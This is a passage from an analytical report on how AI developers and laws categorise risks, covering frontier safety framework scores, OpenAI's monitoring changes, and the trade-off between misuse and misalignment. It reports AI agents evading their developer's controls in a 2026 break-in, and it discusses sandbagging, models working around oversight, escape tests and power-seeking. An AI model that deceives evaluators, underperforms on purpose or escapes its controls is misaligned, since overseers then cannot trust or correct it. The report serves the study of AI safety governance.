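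The link between a risk category and a responsible team looks weaker, since a category can apparently stay in use after the team responsible for it is dissolved. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August and gave the team's duties to other groups. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* shows that the company still used the cyber category in November, when it limited a new hacking model to vetted customers.

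### Commitments to look for unknown risks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it assesses and what it will do about them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of these for the research organisation SaferAI, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention a practice, and 10% means it barely acknowledges it. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

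Nine of the 12 companies scored 0% on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, and the other three scored at most 10%. Amazon and G42 indicate that red teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA writes that it may test for "emerging risks", but none of them describes a process for finding new categories.

Companies scored a little better on noticing new risks after release. Meta and Cohere scored 50%, while nine companies scored 10% or less. Meta's process allows for adding "entirely new risk domains" and designing tests for them, but it starts only when a model could enable somebody to carry out a whole threat scenario. That may be too late for a danger that nobody has written a scenario about.

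In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, introduced in late 2023, OpenAI acknowledged that its list of risk categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and committed to a workstream for finding and adding new ones. Stelling and colleagues found no such commitment in the 2025 version.

These scores measure what companies promise in one kind of document. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper but got no credit because its framework didn't commit the company to doing it. A company could also promise a search and never carry it out. The criteria come from an earlier paper that shares an author with this one, and SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. Other assessors might reach somewhat different scores, but they would probably not find a strong commitment in a framework that scored zero on every criterion here.

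The assessment also shows that naming a risk doesn't guarantee strong measures against it. Many of the frameworks name loss of control as a risk, yet the median score for measures against it was 6%. The median for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%. The best scores were 74% for protecting models from theft, 40% for safeguards against misuse and 30% for measures against loss of control. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow security methods from an established profession, whereas the other methods are still new. If so, the attention a category receives depends partly on whether people already know how to address it.

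### How a risk gets into a company's framework

OpenAI tracks three categories of capabilities: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five conditions a capability must meet before OpenAI treats it as relevant. The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible.

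Requiring a danger to be measurable reverses part of the proposed sequence, because the risk then needs a test before it can have a category. Cohere applies similar reasoning when it excludes AI systems that copy themselves or act autonomously, explaining that studies of these risks are "limited in their methodological maturity" (quoted in Stelling et al.). A risk can then remain without a category because it has no test, while nobody is responsible for building the test because the risk has no category.

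OpenAI partly avoids this circularity with a second group of "Research Categories" for dangers it can't yet measure well, such as autonomous replication and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test. The Decoder reports that OpenAI was developing threat models and tests for these dangers. A risk in neither group still has no similar way to enter the framework.

Malware meant for one company that also shuts down hospitals fits OpenAI's Preparedness Framework better than it fits most typologies. The framework's categories concern what a model can do, and a model that can write self-copying malware is dangerous whether or not the user foresees the spread. The gap is more likely to appear when OpenAI chooses safeguards. If it plans only for users who want as much damage as possible, it may never consider what a careless user could do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness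 Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, also points out that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, so dangerous biological skills alone wouldn't trigger them.

The other two companies, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, group risks differently. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Stelling and colleagues scored, set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and for automated AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a version that dropped the promise to pause unilaterally, and explained its reasons at length. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. DeepMind also tracks "instrumental reasoning" under loss of control, which is roughly a model's ability to work around human oversight in pursuit of a goal. Stelling and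 colleagues found that only DeepMind covered all four areas they looked for. But most companies, including these, gave little or no explanation of why they left other risks out.

### A category that disappeared and came back

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change what people believe or do, but the 2025 version made it neither a tracked category nor a research category. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presented the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, accepts that society has to provide much of the response to persuasion, but argues that developers should still track it.

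Harmful manipulation then returned as one of four categories in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names this risk, so the law seems to be why OpenAI restored a category it had removed.

OpenAI brought back little more than the heading for manipulation. For the other three categories, it estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be and describes three tiers of capability. Under cyber offence, for example, a model reaches the top tier if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Manipulation has no tiers, and OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring a model after release works better against influence campaigns than testing it beforehand. That may be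 right, since a campaign's success depends on how many accounts it uses and who sees the messages. But a definition and a legal duty have so far not produced a threshold for manipulation.

### What changed after the incidents of 2026

After the July break-in at Hugging Face, by contrast, OpenAI took many measures without naming a new risk category. It wrote in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and promised to revise the framework, but the changes it described were to monitoring, alignment and security.

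The clearest lesson concerned monitoring, where OpenAI had a gap in its list of risky activities rather than in a list of risks. It had concentrated on internal use of its best models and on one kind of training, because it considered these its riskiest work, and so hadn't covered every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all such training and evaluation with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the run. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use.

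Two later OpenAI documents continue in the same direction. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September, sets up a process for tracking and disclosing unexpected or concerning model behaviour and comes with six reports. This is probably the closest OpenAI has come to restoring its search for new risks, although it covers only what models do wrong, not, for example, what their owners do with them. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes training without live internet access and a requirement for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. The company also has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the test environment or contact agents they shouldn't be able to reach.

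All of this helps against accident–misuse risks, whatever OpenAI calls them. But the company acted after the harm had happened. A category for these risks might have been more useful in June, when staff were deciding whether to let a cyber test with suspicious activity continue.

### Mixed cases in Google DeepMind's plan

Google DeepMind's research plan leaves structural risks to others, though Shah and colleagues expect some of its technical work to help regulators address them. It leaves mistakes to ordinary safety engineering, because a mistake involves no adversary. The plan lists four measures against mistakes: making systems more capable, keeping them away from situations with extreme stakes, automatically checking that their actions are safe, and deploying them in stages.

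This reasoning works for a company that runs a power grid, but much less well when the person making the mistake is an attacker. The malware's spread to hospitals is a mistake in the sense that nobody wanted it, but the attacker would have to be the one to test the code and release it in stages, and he has little reason to do so. The developer can't assume that ordinary engineering practice will guard against mistakes by people misusing its model.

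Shah and colleagues would handle cases that mix several areas mainly by combining the existing mitigations from each. This should work fairly well for the malware. Authorised security tests are more difficult, because the plan's own defence against misuse creates part of the danger. Staff test the safeguards by trying to misuse the model while avoiding real harm. Shah and colleagues suggest giving these testers extra advantages, such as looser safeguards. The first check of what a model can do uses no mitigations. OpenAI used much the same setup for the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

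The plan's defences against misalignment, such as limits on the model's access, would help here if the company also applied them to its misuse tests. Someone who goes through the two lists separately might miss this. The misuse team would see a test that is supposed to remove safeguards, and the misalignment team might be watching the models that employees use for ordinary work.

### What three laws cover

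The EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act each define the AI risks that large developers must manage. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 and later amended it to bring it closer to California's law, so the last column gives the original definition.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as first passed |
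|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Systemic risk | Catastrophic risk | Critical harm |
| Scale | Large-scale harm, with no fixed number | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Named routes to harm | CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime by a model; a model that evades control | A CBRN weapon; unsupervised conduct by a model that would be a crime if a person did it |
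| Duty to look beyond them | Yes | No | No |

Only the Code requires companies to search for risks beyond those it names. A company that signs it must assess the four named risks and also list other systemic risks that its model might pose, using sources such as past incidents and near misses. OpenAI's public summary contains exactly the four named risks, so the search requirement has had no visible effect on its list so far, though the fuller version that OpenAI gives to the EU may include more.

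None of the three definitions depends on whether an attacker wanted the full result, so they suit accident–misuse risks better than many typologies do. If the malware led to 60 deaths in hospitals, those deaths would count in California even though the attacker was thinking only of the company. But California's definition also depends on how the attack was carried out. The case would fit if an AI agent carried out the attack without supervision, but probably not if a person used a model to write the malware and released it himself, because the model did not conduct the attack.

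A second difficulty is how the definitions treat accidents. OpenAI's document defines CBRN risk as the risk of enabling "attacks or accidents", but defines cyber offence only in terms of attacks. Another developer's *Safety Security Framework* (2025) has almost the same wording, and both seem to have taken it from the Code. An engineered pathogen that leaked from a terrorist's laboratory would therefore clearly belong under CBRN, but a cyber test that escaped would have to go under loss of control. That category would fit if the agents had evaded their developer's controls, as they did in July, but less clearly if somebody had left the internet connection open by mistake.

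California's law also requires the harm to come from a single incident. This excludes most harms that add up over years, such as gradual disempowerment, however many people they affect. The Code can cover more of these harms because it has no such condition and asks companies to consider society as a whole.

The laws may even discourage companies from promising to look for unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues report that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A company that promises a search and does it badly might therefore be fined, while one that never made the promise would not. It is still unclear what would count as a violation, so this incentive may be small.

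### How safety measures are spread across risks

If categories determine where effort goes, most safety measures should target a particular risk. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this from the 13 governance documents used to build the MIT typology of mitigations, which include official guidance, draft laws and research reports. About 30% of the measures in these documents concern governance and oversight, such as the structure of a company's board or protection for whistleblowers.

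Seven of the documents explicitly link their measures to particular risks, two do so implicitly, and four don't. Saeri and colleagues considered sorting the measures by risk, but found that more of them fitted a scheme based on the stages of an AI system's life and on whether a measure was technical or social. Many measures evidently help against several risks. A whistleblower policy, for instance, could expose a badly contained test or a plot by a company's managers, even if no typology mentioned either.

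This weakens the claim that no measures help with a risk that has no category. General measures can still help, but the risk will miss out on those that somebody has to design for it, such as a test or a threshold. The counts don't measure effort, because two documents, from the American standards institute NIST and the British government, supply 373 of the 831 measures and may divide their advice more finely than the others do.

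Companies' own testing is much narrower. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the 12 companies monitor only two to four risk areas, while the experts in the Delphi survey saw a real chance of catastrophe in all 24 of the MIT repository's subdomains. The experts may be wrong, but low estimates of the other risks can't explain such a large difference.

### When a fix for one risk worsens another

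A gap can also distort how people judge a solution. An aligned AI system, which tries to do what its designers or users want, is less likely to seize power for itself. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that it is also more useful to someone who wants to become a dictator, and that if several people have such systems, any of them could try to take power.

A simple calculation shows how this affects a company's figures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a misaligned system has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe and an aligned one has a 10% chance of enabling a catastrophic misuse. A new technique raises the chance that the system is aligned from 50% to 90%. The total risk before and after is

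0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%

0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 10% = 12%

The technique is worth using, but a team that measures only misalignment will report that risk fell by 12 percentage points, from 15% to 3%, when total risk fell by only eight. If the people in control are less trustworthy, so that an aligned system has a 40% chance of enabling catastrophic misuse, total risk rises from 35% to 39%, while the team still reports a 12-point fall.

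Much depends on whether misaligned systems would seek power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss the objection that extreme power may be no more useful than a moderate amount, and that a system could do better by specialising. They reply that a system far more capable than people could gain power easily, and that more resources would nearly always help it pursue a goal with no natural end point, such as making as much of something as possible. They also consider that a system might follow a collection of habits instead of one consistent goal, but argue that a very capable system would probably still be able to plan. They present these replies as credible but not conclusive. If the objections are right, the 30% in the example is too high, and alignment has a smaller benefit to weigh against the extra misuse.

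Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that the trade-off between misuse and misalignment risks depends on circumstances. They recommend more robust systems, controls on what systems can do even if they are misaligned, and above all good governance. A company can still notice the trade-off if a typology puts misuse and misalignment under separate headings, but someone has to add up the two risks before the company decides.

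### The case for short lists

A company might reasonably prefer a few well-developed categories to a complete list. Each category in OpenAI's legal framework is supposed to have three tiers, each described precisely enough for staff to test. Using the MIT repository's 24 subdomains as categories would require 72 such descriptions. The example of manipulation suggests that many of them would remain blank, and a long list of blanks could give the false impression that somebody was dealing with the risks.

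Short lists also make it easier to hold a company to its commitments. An outsider can check whether a company ran a particular cyber test and what it did when the model passed the threshold, but would find it much harder to check whether the company was alert enough to anything that might go wrong. Shah and colleagues likewise focus on dangers that require capabilities they can foresee, and leave more speculative ones to later research.

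These are good reasons to limit the number of categories with thresholds, but weaker reasons not to search for new ones, because a company can make specific commitments about a search too. It could promise a certain number of days of open-ended red teaming before each release, publish what the testers found, and state what evidence would be enough to add a category. The early version of OpenAI's framework combined a short list of categories with a workstream for extending it, so the two are compatible on paper.

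### Whether typologies cause the neglect

Companies test for the risks on their lists more than for risks the lists omit. This could be because they use the lists to decide what to test, or because the same people write the lists and choose the tests based on the same priorities. In the second case, adding a category to a list would do little to change what companies test.

OpenAI's handling of manipulation risk supports the second explanation. The company considered the risk a poor fit for testing before release, removed it from its framework, and held much the same view after the law brought the category back. Its response to the Hugging Face break-in also supports this explanation, since it made expensive changes to address a kind of risk that had no category of its own. In both cases, OpenAI's view of the danger seems to have mattered more than whether the danger had its own category.

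There is some evidence for the first explanation too. Experiments with fault trees have shown that people underestimate causes that a diagram leaves out, although those experiments were about cars, not company budgets. When Astra came close to a threshold in an existing category, OpenAI already had rules for deciding what to do. It would have had to invent such rules for an unlisted risk. A list therefore probably does influence how quickly a company acts, even if the company's priorities largely determine which risks are listed.

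Nobody seems to have measured how large this influence is, and a few cases from one company aren't enough to estimate it. The EU's Code could help researchers measure it, because it gives the same four categories to every company that signs, including companies that hadn't already chosen all four. Researchers could compare how those companies' spending on manipulation testing changed after they signed with how it changed over the same period at companies that didn't sign.
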